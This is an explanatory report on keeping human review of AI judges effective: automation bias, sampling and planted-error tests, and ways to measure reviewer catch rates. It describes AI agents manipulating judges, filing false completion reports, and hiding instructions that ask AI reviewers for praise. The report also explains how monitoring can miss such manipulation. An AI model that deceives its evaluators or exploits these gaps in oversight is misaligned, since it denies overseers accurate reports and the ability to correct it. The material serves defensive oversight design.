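The comparison groups explain part of the difference. In the meal experiment, participants who saw the suggestion at once could copy it without studying the picture, so forcing may have been what first made them look. In the heart-sound trial, physicians in every group heard the recording before answering, so forcing could add less.

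The errors also differed in how easy they were to confirm. If the AI leaves rice off its list of ingredients, anyone can see the mistake by looking at the plate. But a physician who hears a murmur and then reads the AI's verdict of "normal" learns only that either the physician or the AI is wrong. The physicians rated their skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5 on average, and they had just read that the AI was right 96% of the time.

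Deferring was reasonable on that information. Suppose a physician working alone is right 75% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI really is 96% accurate, it will be right in eight out of nine disagreements. Thinking harder before seeing the verdict doesn't change those odds. The physicians went wrong because the 96% figure was no longer true and the screen didn't show this. A pipeline that displays its AI judge's accuracy should therefore base the figure on recent cases and show the date it was last checked.

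Forcing did not bring people back to what they could do alone in either experiment. But a pipeline that collects first judgments can use them directly, because the verdict has not yet influenced them. Under the same assumptions, the physicians' first judgments would have disagreed with the AI on 30% of cases in the first block, then 45%, 50% and 75%. A physician working through ten sounds at a time could easily miss that trend, but a program that totals disagreements across 24 physicians would show it clearly.

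The pipeline can also send each disagreement to a second reviewer instead of asking the first to settle it. If the AI judge is 90% accurate and reviewers are 75% accurate, 1,000 cases with two possible answers produce about 300 disagreements, which include 75 of the AI's 100 errors. That is far more of the AI's errors than reviewers in either experiment caught after seeing the verdict, but a second reviewer has to check about 300 cases.

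Comparing a reviewer's first judgment with the AI judge's verdict is less useful when someone is manipulating the judge. A rising disagreement rate reveals a judge that fails often, but a manipulator may need only one wrong verdict in a thousand, which won't noticeably change the rate. The reviewer's first judgment is also not fully independent if the AI judge chose the extracts she read, because that choice influenced her before she saw any verdict.

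### Decisions that another person can check

Auditing has long required reviewers to leave a record. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. She bases that opinion on audit evidence, such as contracts, letters from banks and her own recalculations, and documents what she did, what she found and why she reached her conclusion. The standard on audit documentation, ISA 230, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work. A senior colleague then reviews the file, and for listed companies someone outside the team also reviews the most important judgments.

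The Financial Reporting Council regulates auditors in the UK. Its *AI in audit* (2025) suggests that an audit file should explain what an AI tool does and why the team thought it appropriate, and should record the tool's version and the data or prompts it received. A team that checks all of the tool's outputs against the sources they cite may need to write less about the tool. An evaluation pipeline could follow the same principle, since a record of the evidence a reviewer checked is more useful than a general description of the AI judge.

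The same document uses an invented case to show what a good reason looks like. An AI tool searches a retailer's accounting entries for signs of fraud and flags some whose values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The auditors confirm that the values are correct, but the firm's rules also require them to understand why flagging those entries was reasonable. If the flagged values are normal, the unflagged entries with the same description may be the unusual ones, so the auditors examine those too. They find that the transactions are genuine but have the wrong description.

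Asking why the AI reached its verdict led the auditor to check entries it had not flagged. She would never have looked at them if she had written only "checked, no fraud." Most readers in the mammography experiments failed to look beyond what the AI had marked.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives more detail on how people should review an AI's output. The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), calls it the first from any audit regulator in the world. The guidance says that reviewers need enough expertise to spot deficiencies and should be aware of automation bias. Their review may also involve forming an independent view to compare with the output, which means reading the source if the output is a summary, or thinking of the risks themselves if it is a list of ways the accounts could be wrong.

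The guidance doesn't say whether the auditor should do this before or after reading the AI's list. The order probably matters more for a list of risks than for a summary. An auditor can check a summary against its source at any time, but may find it harder to think of a sixth risk after reading five plausible ones.

The guidance also suggests including the tool's chain of thought with each output, along with references to the information it considered, so that auditors don't misread the output. The references are the safer part of that suggestion, judging by how the DeepMind raters performed when they could see the AI's reasoning.

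### When auditors give the AI too little weight

Auditors have also shown the opposite of automation bias. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's own estimate of a complex figure, such as how many of a bank's loans will go unpaid. Some learned that the evidence came from a human specialist, and others that it came from their firm's AI system. Those who thought it came from the AI proposed smaller changes to the company's figure, especially when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

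Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a computer's advice more than the same advice from a person. Because the experiment compared sources, it shows that auditors gave AI evidence less weight, but not which weight was right. Still, the discount benefits the company under audit. An AI agent under evaluation would benefit in the same way if a reviewer dismissed the AI judge's warning about it, which is called a false overturn in other pipelines.

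Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors are likely to use the source of evidence as a mental shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking hard about the evidence. If so, procedures that force a reviewer to examine the evidence might reduce aversion as well as automation bias. In a later study, reported by Gies College of Business (2025), Commerford and Jenny Ulla found that how a firm describes its AI's adaptability influences how much people trust and rely on the AI.

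### The same mark with a different label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. They attributed the suggested mark at random to either a colleague or an AI system, and only this label differed between the two versions. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh, while others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too generous.

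| Average distance from the fair mark | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggested mark too generous | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI. The estimated difference was 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, fields and counties, while the raw averages in the table differ by 14%. The label did not significantly affect how much teachers corrected generous marks.

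The label's effect was small compared with the error that remained under every label. The list made the fair mark easy to work out, yet teachers' marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. The suggested 5 may have anchored them, but some may have given partial credit, and no group marked the work without a suggestion for comparison.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted the harsh AI mark because they saw the AI grader as competent. That explanation is shaky because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, and they gave those ratings only after choosing their marks.

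Auditors gave an AI's evidence less weight than a person's, and perhaps too little, while teachers gave an AI's harsh mark more weight than a person's. It is therefore unsafe to assume that reviewers in a new pipeline will lean in a particular direction. In both experiments, people who saw the AI label moved less from the figure already on file, which was management's estimate for the auditors and the suggested mark for the teachers. That may be a coincidence, and it did not hold for generous marks.

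The label should stay visible because a reviewer needs to know whether a statement comes from a program, a model or a colleague. But the reason she records should make sense no matter who or what produced the verdict. For example, she could write "the fourth answer is correct and earned no marks", but not "the AI is usually strict".

### Writing the criteria before the AI applies them

People can also commit to criteria for a good answer before an AI judges any answers. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a prototype for this. An expert reads some answers to a question and notes the pieces of information that matter, called nuggets. She marks each one as a must-have, a should-have or something to avoid. The AI may tidy her wording but may not propose nuggets. It then searches every answer for each nugget and returns a grade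 with the supporting quotations.

Before committing to a nugget, the expert can see which answers it would match. A nugget that matches none is probably worded too narrowly, and one that matches all of them won't separate good answers from poor ones.

In the second-floor case, an expert who had read the three passages would write a criterion that the answer must give the range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. An AI judge would then find that the assistant's answer lacks this range. The judge wouldn't need the passages, because the criterion already states the range.

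This method saves expert effort because one set of nuggets serves every system that answers the same question, whereas a first judgment takes new work each time. The saving disappears when every case is different, as with social media posts or long agent runs. For these, people could write only general criteria, such as a rule that an agent must not change its own permissions.

Dietz designed the method to avoid anchoring, but the expert still reads AI-written answers while she decides what matters. Dietz therefore recommends showing the answers in random order without the systems' names. The criteria also cover only what the expert thought of, so an agent that misbehaves in an unforeseen way passes. The AI still does the matching. If it wrongly reports that a nugget is present, a person can check its quotation, but if it overlooks one of the nuggets to avoid, there is no quotation to check.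 The paper reports no experiment on whether reviewers catch more errors this way.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires some of this for high-risk AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues write that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, in addition to the duties mentioned at the start, such as staying alert to automation bias. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, adds that hospitals must appoint qualified people with the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off.

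The radiologists' training video and the DeepMind raters' on-screen warnings suggest that vigilance is a weak protection if it means only knowing about automation bias. An organisation could train its reviewers in the bias, record that they completed the training and still have a low catch rate. A better sign of vigilance is how often its reviewers keep a correct first judgment after seeing a wrong verdict.

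### A record with four fields

A short form can put these ideas into practice. Suppose two agents each worked on the payments service described earlier and had to look for similar faults in the rest of the code. The AI judge passed both runs.

| Field | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, before the verdict | "Fail. The agent never opened the file for partial refunds." | "Pass. The agent checked every file." |
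| Evidence opened | List of files the agent read; partial-refunds file | The agent's final report |
| Reason for agreeing | – | "The agent checked every file and found nothing." |
| Reason for overturning | "The partial-refunds file has the same fault, at line 88." | – |

A second reviewer can confirm the first decision in a minute by going to line 88. The second decision looks just as definite, but its reason depends on which files the agent read, and the reviewer who made it opened only the agent's own report. The second reviewer can therefore see that the reason is unsupported before she knows whether it is true. An ordinary log would have recorded only that one reviewer overturned a verdict and another accepted one.

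The first field should lock when the verdict appears, or reviewers will revise it to match. A program should fill in the second by logging what the reviewer opens, because her own statement that she examined the case is weak evidence of what she read. The log shows which material she never opened, though it can't prove that she understood the rest.

The last two fields should take equal effort to complete. Otherwise, the form will add to the pressure radiologists seemed to feel to agree with the AI when its results stayed on file. "I agree with the AI" is not a reason, so the reviewer should have to record what evidence would have shown the verdict to be wrong and what she found when she looked for it.

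Reviewers can still write reasons they didn't have at the time, or ask a chatbot to write them, as some conference referees did with whole reviews. Comparing the reasons with the log of opened evidence will catch those who do this carelessly. The first reviewer's conclusion can also anchor the second reviewer, so on some cases the second reviewer should record her own judgment before she sees the form.

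No experiment has tested this form, and it takes time. If it adds 40 seconds to each case, 1,000 cases need another 11 hours. The FRC warns that too much documentation can take time away from work that would do more for quality. A pipeline could require the first judgment on every case, since that may take only a click once the reviewer has read the material. It could require written reasons only for disagreements and for cases where a missed error would do serious harm.

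Recording the first judgment also helps a designer find out why errors get through. Suppose 100 wrong verdicts are later found, and the forms show that reviewers judged 60 of those cases correctly before they saw the verdict but switched to a wrong answer in 15 of them afterwards. Sending cases to a second reviewer when the first judgment disagreed with the verdict would have given another chance to catch those 15 errors. Reviewers judged the other 40 cases wrongly both times, so the designer should look at what evidence the screen gave them and how much time they had.

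## Sampling cases and testing reviewers with planted errors

A record of first judgments helps explain why errors got through, but only after someone has found the errors. A team can look for them by having people review a random sample of the cases that the AI would otherwise settle alone. It can also plant cases with verdicts it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Cases that no person would see

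Sending people only the cases on which the AI judge is unsure worked well in the DeepMind pipeline, where the errors didn't come from manipulation. But if manipulation makes the judge confidently wrong about a case, that case never reaches a person. Sending people only flagged cases fails in the same way, because the manipulated verdict is "no problem found".

The remedy is to draw some of the remaining cases at random. How many depends on the share of verdicts that are manipulated, p, and the share of those that reviewers catch, c. A randomly drawn case leads to a catch only if it is manipulated and the reviewer notices, which has probability pc. The chance that n cases in a row lead to no catch is (1 − pc)^n, so

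chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − pc)^n.

Setting this to 95% and solving gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pc), or roughly 3 divided by pc.

| Share of verdicts manipulated | Reviewers catch all | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 cases | 600 cases | 1,500 cases |
| 0.1% | 3,000 cases | 6,000 cases | 15,000 cases |

A screen that doubles the catch rate therefore halves the reading.

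If 1,500 cases produce no catch, pc (the manipulation rate times the catch rate) is probably below 0.2%. That could mean that under 1% of verdicts are manipulated and reviewers catch 20% of them, or just as well that 3% are manipulated and reviewers catch 5%. The team can't infer much about the manipulation rate from a clean sample until it has measured the catch rate some other way.

Reviewers also overturn some correct verdicts along with the manipulated ones. Suppose 1% of 1,500 verdicts are manipulated and reviewers catch a fifth of them, or 3 of 15. If they also overturn 2% of the correct verdicts, they add about 30 false overturns, and a second reviewer has to check all of the roughly 33 cases to identify the 3 manipulated ones.

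The formula assumes that reviewers have an independent chance of catching the manipulation in each case, which is wrong if a manipulator uses the same trick throughout. If there is a 20% chance that the reviewers can see through the trick at all, their chance of catching it never rises above 20%, however many cases they read. Giving part of the sample to people with more time and the complete raw input offers some protection.

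The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests auditing a set share of decision logs, such as 10%, including cases with different outcomes. A fixed percentage is a poor guide to how many cases to check for manipulation. Ten percent of 1,000 cases is 100. If 1% of cases are manipulated and reviewers catch a fifth of those they see, a sample of 100 gives only an 18% chance of catching at least one. Ten percent of a million cases is 100,000, far more than the team needs.

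The advice to include different outcomes is sound, but passes should make up most of the sample because an agent under evaluation gains from a false pass. The pipeline should draw the sample after the verdict is final, in a way that neither the agent nor the judge can predict. It should also mix sampled cases with flagged ones so that reviewers can't tell which cases the judge thought safe.

### Why people miss rare errors

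Nearly every case in a random sample is sound, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders worry about inattentive staff missing the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

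People might miss rare targets because they see them less well, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from non-targets, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before reporting a target. Radiologists also use "sensitivity" to mean the share of cancers they find.

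In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may exaggerate the effect, but its direction was consistent.

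Both quantities can be computed from a catch rate and a false overturn rate. Write z(x) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the curve below it, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. Then

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false overturn rate)

criterion = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false overturn rate)].

A reviewer with a higher criterion is more reluctant to overturn the AI's verdict. The table applies the formulas to Screens A and B from the invented example near the start.

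| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 37% | 21% |
| False overturn rate | 10% | 2% |
| z(catch rate) | −0.33 | −0.81 |
| z(false overturn rate) | −1.28 | −2.05 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Criterion | 0.81 | 1.43 |

Reviewers catch fewer errors with Screen B because they are more reluctant to overturn verdicts, but by this measure they are better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones. If they were willing to wrongly overturn 10% of correct verdicts, as reviewers do with Screen A, they would catch about 49% of the errors instead of 37%. A team that wants to catch more errors should therefore keep Screen B and encourage its reviewers to overturn verdicts more readily.

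That conclusion assumes that the strength of the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for both kinds of case. Screen B's advantage would also disappear if its actual rate of false overturns were 4% rather than 2%, and distinguishing those rates with reasonable confidence takes more than 1,100 correctly judged cases for each rate.

An AI's advice can change people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before saying yes, without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation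 had about the same criterion as those with no AI. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

How readily reviewers should object to the AI's advice depends on the aim. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), if every error counts the same, a person who is less accurate than the AI does better by leaning towards accepting its advice. A team looking for sabotage would want its reviewers to object more often than that.

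AI overseers also have a criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models also saw customer reviews, and when a recommendation broke a requirement, one of the reviews exposed the error. The researchers varied the trace, an account of the steps the recommending system had supposedly taken.

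| | No trace | Detailed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 99% | 100% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 39% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 2.42 | 2.66 |
| Criterion | −0.94 | −1.59 |

The trace made the models more suspicious but no worse at telling right from wrong. A team that looked only at accuracy would conclude that they had become worse judges. In this version of the test, the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. Adding the names sharply reduced false rejections, though in three of the five models false rejections still rose as the trace grew more elaborate. The other two models barely reacted to the trace.

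The experiment tested AI models, not people, so it doesn't show that a long trace makes a human reviewer suspicious. In most of the human experiments, explanations instead led people to accept wrong verdicts. But where an AI overseer filters cases for human reviewers, the reviewers receive its false alarms.

### What airports learned from planting threats

Real bombs almost never appear in luggage, so airports have for years tested screeners with a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who finds too few to retrain and pass an exam before returning to work.

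In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from their own airport. About 34% looked wrong. For example, a weapon seemed to pass through a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. These flaws appeared in 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

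Screeners at that airport found 88% of the planted threats. If they found all the unrealistic ones, they found only about 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise a more serious worry, that screeners might look for signs of a fake image instead of looking for weapons. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that planted errors have unusually tidy explanations could look for tidy explanations instead of errors.

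Planted targets may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare letter among similar ones, and the experimenters added trials that always contained a target. In one of the four experiments, this raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

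The benefit depended on what the experimenters planted. When students had to look for either a T or an O and every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the planted trials, which may explain the difference.

The participants were students looking at letters, and Becker and colleagues leave open how far the result applies to complex tasks. If it does apply, reviewers who see only planted false quotations will get better at spotting false quotations. Their measured catch rate will rise, and the team may mistake this for improvement at spotting manipulation in general.

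Other results give less support for planting errors to improve reviewers' performance, so the case for planting them to measure it is stronger. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each image.

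### Building a planted error

A good planted error starts from a real case. Suppose a team has thoroughly checked a run in which an agent reviewed the code of a payments service and opened every file. The team copies the log, removes the steps where the agent opened the partial-refunds file, and leaves the final report unchanged, so its claim of a complete review is now false. The AI judge then writes its explanation for a "pass" in the usual format, because one written by staff might stand out.

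Someone has to confirm that the finished screen still lets a reviewer find the planted error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible from whether the overseer can detect them. If finding the error requires the list of opened files and that list isn't available, a miss is caused by the screen. Other reviewers should see the unedited run, so the team learns how often people overturn a correct verdict on nearly identical material.

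The errors should differ in kind as well as in subject.

| Planted error | Example | What a catch requires |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A verdict the judge really got wrong last month | Ordinary care |
| Missing input | "No error found" on the second-floor answer | Reading the three passages |
| Selective evidence | Genuine quotations that omit the damaging line | Reading around the quotations |
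| False report | A "complete" review with 11 files unread | Checking the list of files |
| Hidden instruction | A weak paper that asks AI systems for praise | Judging the paper on its merits |

The team should report the catch rate for each kind of planted error, because a manipulator will use whichever works best. Reviewers could catch 50% of the errors on average but only 5% of the cases with selective evidence. People who know the review screen well should write some of the errors, trying to get them past the reviewers, and should see which earlier attempts succeeded. Even then, the measured rate is probably too high, since a real attacker may think of something the team did not.

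To check whether planted cases are recognisable, the team can give a few reviewers a mix of planted and real cases and ask them to guess which are planted. If they guess much better than chance, the catch rate partly measures reviewers' skill at spotting tests.

Feedback makes planted errors more useful but also teaches reviewers the pattern. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, students without feedback improved only on the letter planted most often, while those with feedback also improved somewhat on the other letter. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift towards answering "nothing there", presumably because nearly all the feedback confirms that answer. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers which planted errors they missed, but not to tell them each time they correctly pass a sound case. The team can also reserve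 some kinds of error for measurement and never reveal them.

Planted cases must stay out of the real results, so the pipeline should remove them before a decision enters training data, counts towards a release or takes down somebody's post. It should also keep the list of planted cases where neither the reviewers nor the AI judge can read it. EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only where this harms neither the operators' performance nor any individual, and asks organisations to record accuracy and speed each time. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information.

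The test records also need to be complete. GAO, the US government's auditor, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration make sure airports submit complete results from their planted threats. A team that loses the results from its busiest shifts will probably overestimate its catch rate.

Even with perfect records, planting errors can distort the measured catch rate. If one case in 50 is planted and real manipulation is far rarer, reviewers encounter errors much more often than they otherwise would, so the rate applies only while the planting continues. A team that tests its reviewers for a week and stops should expect them to drift back towards accepting everything.

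### Comparing two screens

Planted errors also allow a fair comparison between screens. Suppose the team expects catch rates of 21% and 37%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation for the number of planted errors per screen is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.21 × 0.79 + 0.37 × 0.63] / (0.37 − 0.21)² ≈ 120.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more planted errors. To tell 21% from 29%, the team would need about 460 per screen.

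These figures assume that every planted error is an independent test, but each reviewer sees several, and a careful reviewer catches more of them than a careless one. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of planted errors each reviewer sees and r is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. If each person sees 10 and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the team needs about 230 planted errors and 23 or 24 reviewers per screen.

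Planting more errors for the same few reviewers soon stops helping. With r at 0.1 and 12 reviewers per screen, no number of planted errors would be enough. A small team should have each reviewer use both screens, with different cases on each and the order randomised. Using the same reviewers on both screens removes most of the differences between people from the comparison, and randomising the order avoids the problem in several of the radiology experiments, where one display always came last.

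The planted errors need variety for the same reason. If all the reviewers see the same six errors, the team learns only which screen is better for those six.

If one case in 50 is planted, collecting 230 planted cases takes 11,500 reviews per screen, which may be months of work. A separate test session is faster, but reviewers who know they are in a test may read more carefully than usual. Participants should already know the task, because practice removed most of the evidence display's benefit in the DeepMind experiment.

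The team also has to decide beforehand what result would be good enough, and the law gives little guidance on this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards for when oversight is "effective" are still hard to define.

### Signs of a failing screen

Ordinary logs can reveal trouble before a full test does.

| Sign | How to check | Harmless explanation |
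|---|---|---|
| Near-total agreement with the judge | Compare the share overturned with the judge's error rate | The judge is nearly always right |
| Very short viewing times | Compare with the time it takes to read the material | The case is clear from the first lines |
| Evidence never opened | Log which files and links reviewers open | The main screen already shows enough |
| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | Compare confidence on planted errors caught and missed | Too few planted errors to tell |

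The agreement rate limits the catch rate. If the judge gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and reviewers agree with 99.5% of its verdicts, they overturn only 5, so they catch at most 5% of its errors. Data protection law may also treat reviewers' decisions as solely automated if they routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they assessed its outputs. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the ICO's view that organisations should flag such reviewers.

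Viewing time is better for detecting that a reviewer didn't read a transcript than for confirming that they did. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on a transcript that takes ten minutes to read has not read it, but one who leaves it open for ten minutes may have been doing something else.

If reviewers hesitate more when they are wrong, the pipeline can send hesitant decisions to a second person. Among the AI overseers that Chen and colleagues tested, one model's confidence fell by 15.7 points out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work. The model most prone to such errors averaged 94.4 when it made them and 94.9 when it correctly accepted work, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. In the Microsoft browsing experiment, people who used the new screen also seemed to lose the drop in confidence that would warn of a mistake.

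Managers should be careful about turning these signs into targets. EDPS lists override frequency and error detection rate as possible performance measures. A reviewer can meet an override target by overturning a tenth of all verdicts at random, which gives her a sensitivity of zero.

### Differences between reviewers

A catch rate for a whole team can hide large differences between its members. In a 2026 study of face recognition, nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of their ability, and researchers compared their judgments of how similar faces looked with those of six algorithms. Roddel (2026) reports in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* that ability varied widely and that people who were better at recognising faces matched the algorithms' judgments at least 15% more often. The study's lead author, David Dobolyi, says in CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can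 catch an AI mistake?* (2026) that people need "a measure of how good a person is at this task", just as AI models do.

The study measured people's agreement with the algorithms, not how many of the algorithms' errors they caught. Skilled people may agree with a good algorithm because both are usually right, but a reviewer who defers to it would also agree. A team therefore can't use agreement to pick its best reviewers. It needs each person's results on planted errors and on cases without errors.

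Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. If she catches 8 of 20, the 95% interval for her true rate runs from about 19% to 64%. If the team retrains anyone who scores below 30% on 20 planted errors, a reviewer whose true rate is 40% has a one-in-eight chance of being retrained. Pooling results over several months is fairer, and the team can then give the riskiest cases to the reviewers who catch the most.

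### How often to test again

The best interval between tests is an open question, but a team can calculate how soon it would notice a decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 20%, it needs about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after it, and more once it corrects for repeated reviewers. If one case in 50 is planted, that means at least 4,000 reviews in each period. A team that reviews 4,000 cases a month could compare one month with the next, while a team that reviews 1,000 would have to compare four-month periods or plant errors more often.

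Some events call for a new test regardless of the schedule. EDPS advises re-evaluating the oversight procedure whenever the automated system changes, because a change in the system's logic can make reviewers' training obsolete. A redesigned screen, a new kind of case or a newly discovered method of manipulation can also invalidate the old catch rate.

EDPS also recommends periodically testing people's decisions without the AI's support. If reviewers working without the AI find 60% of a set of planted errors, and similar reviewers who can see its verdict find 30%, then seeing the verdict halves the number of errors the team catches.
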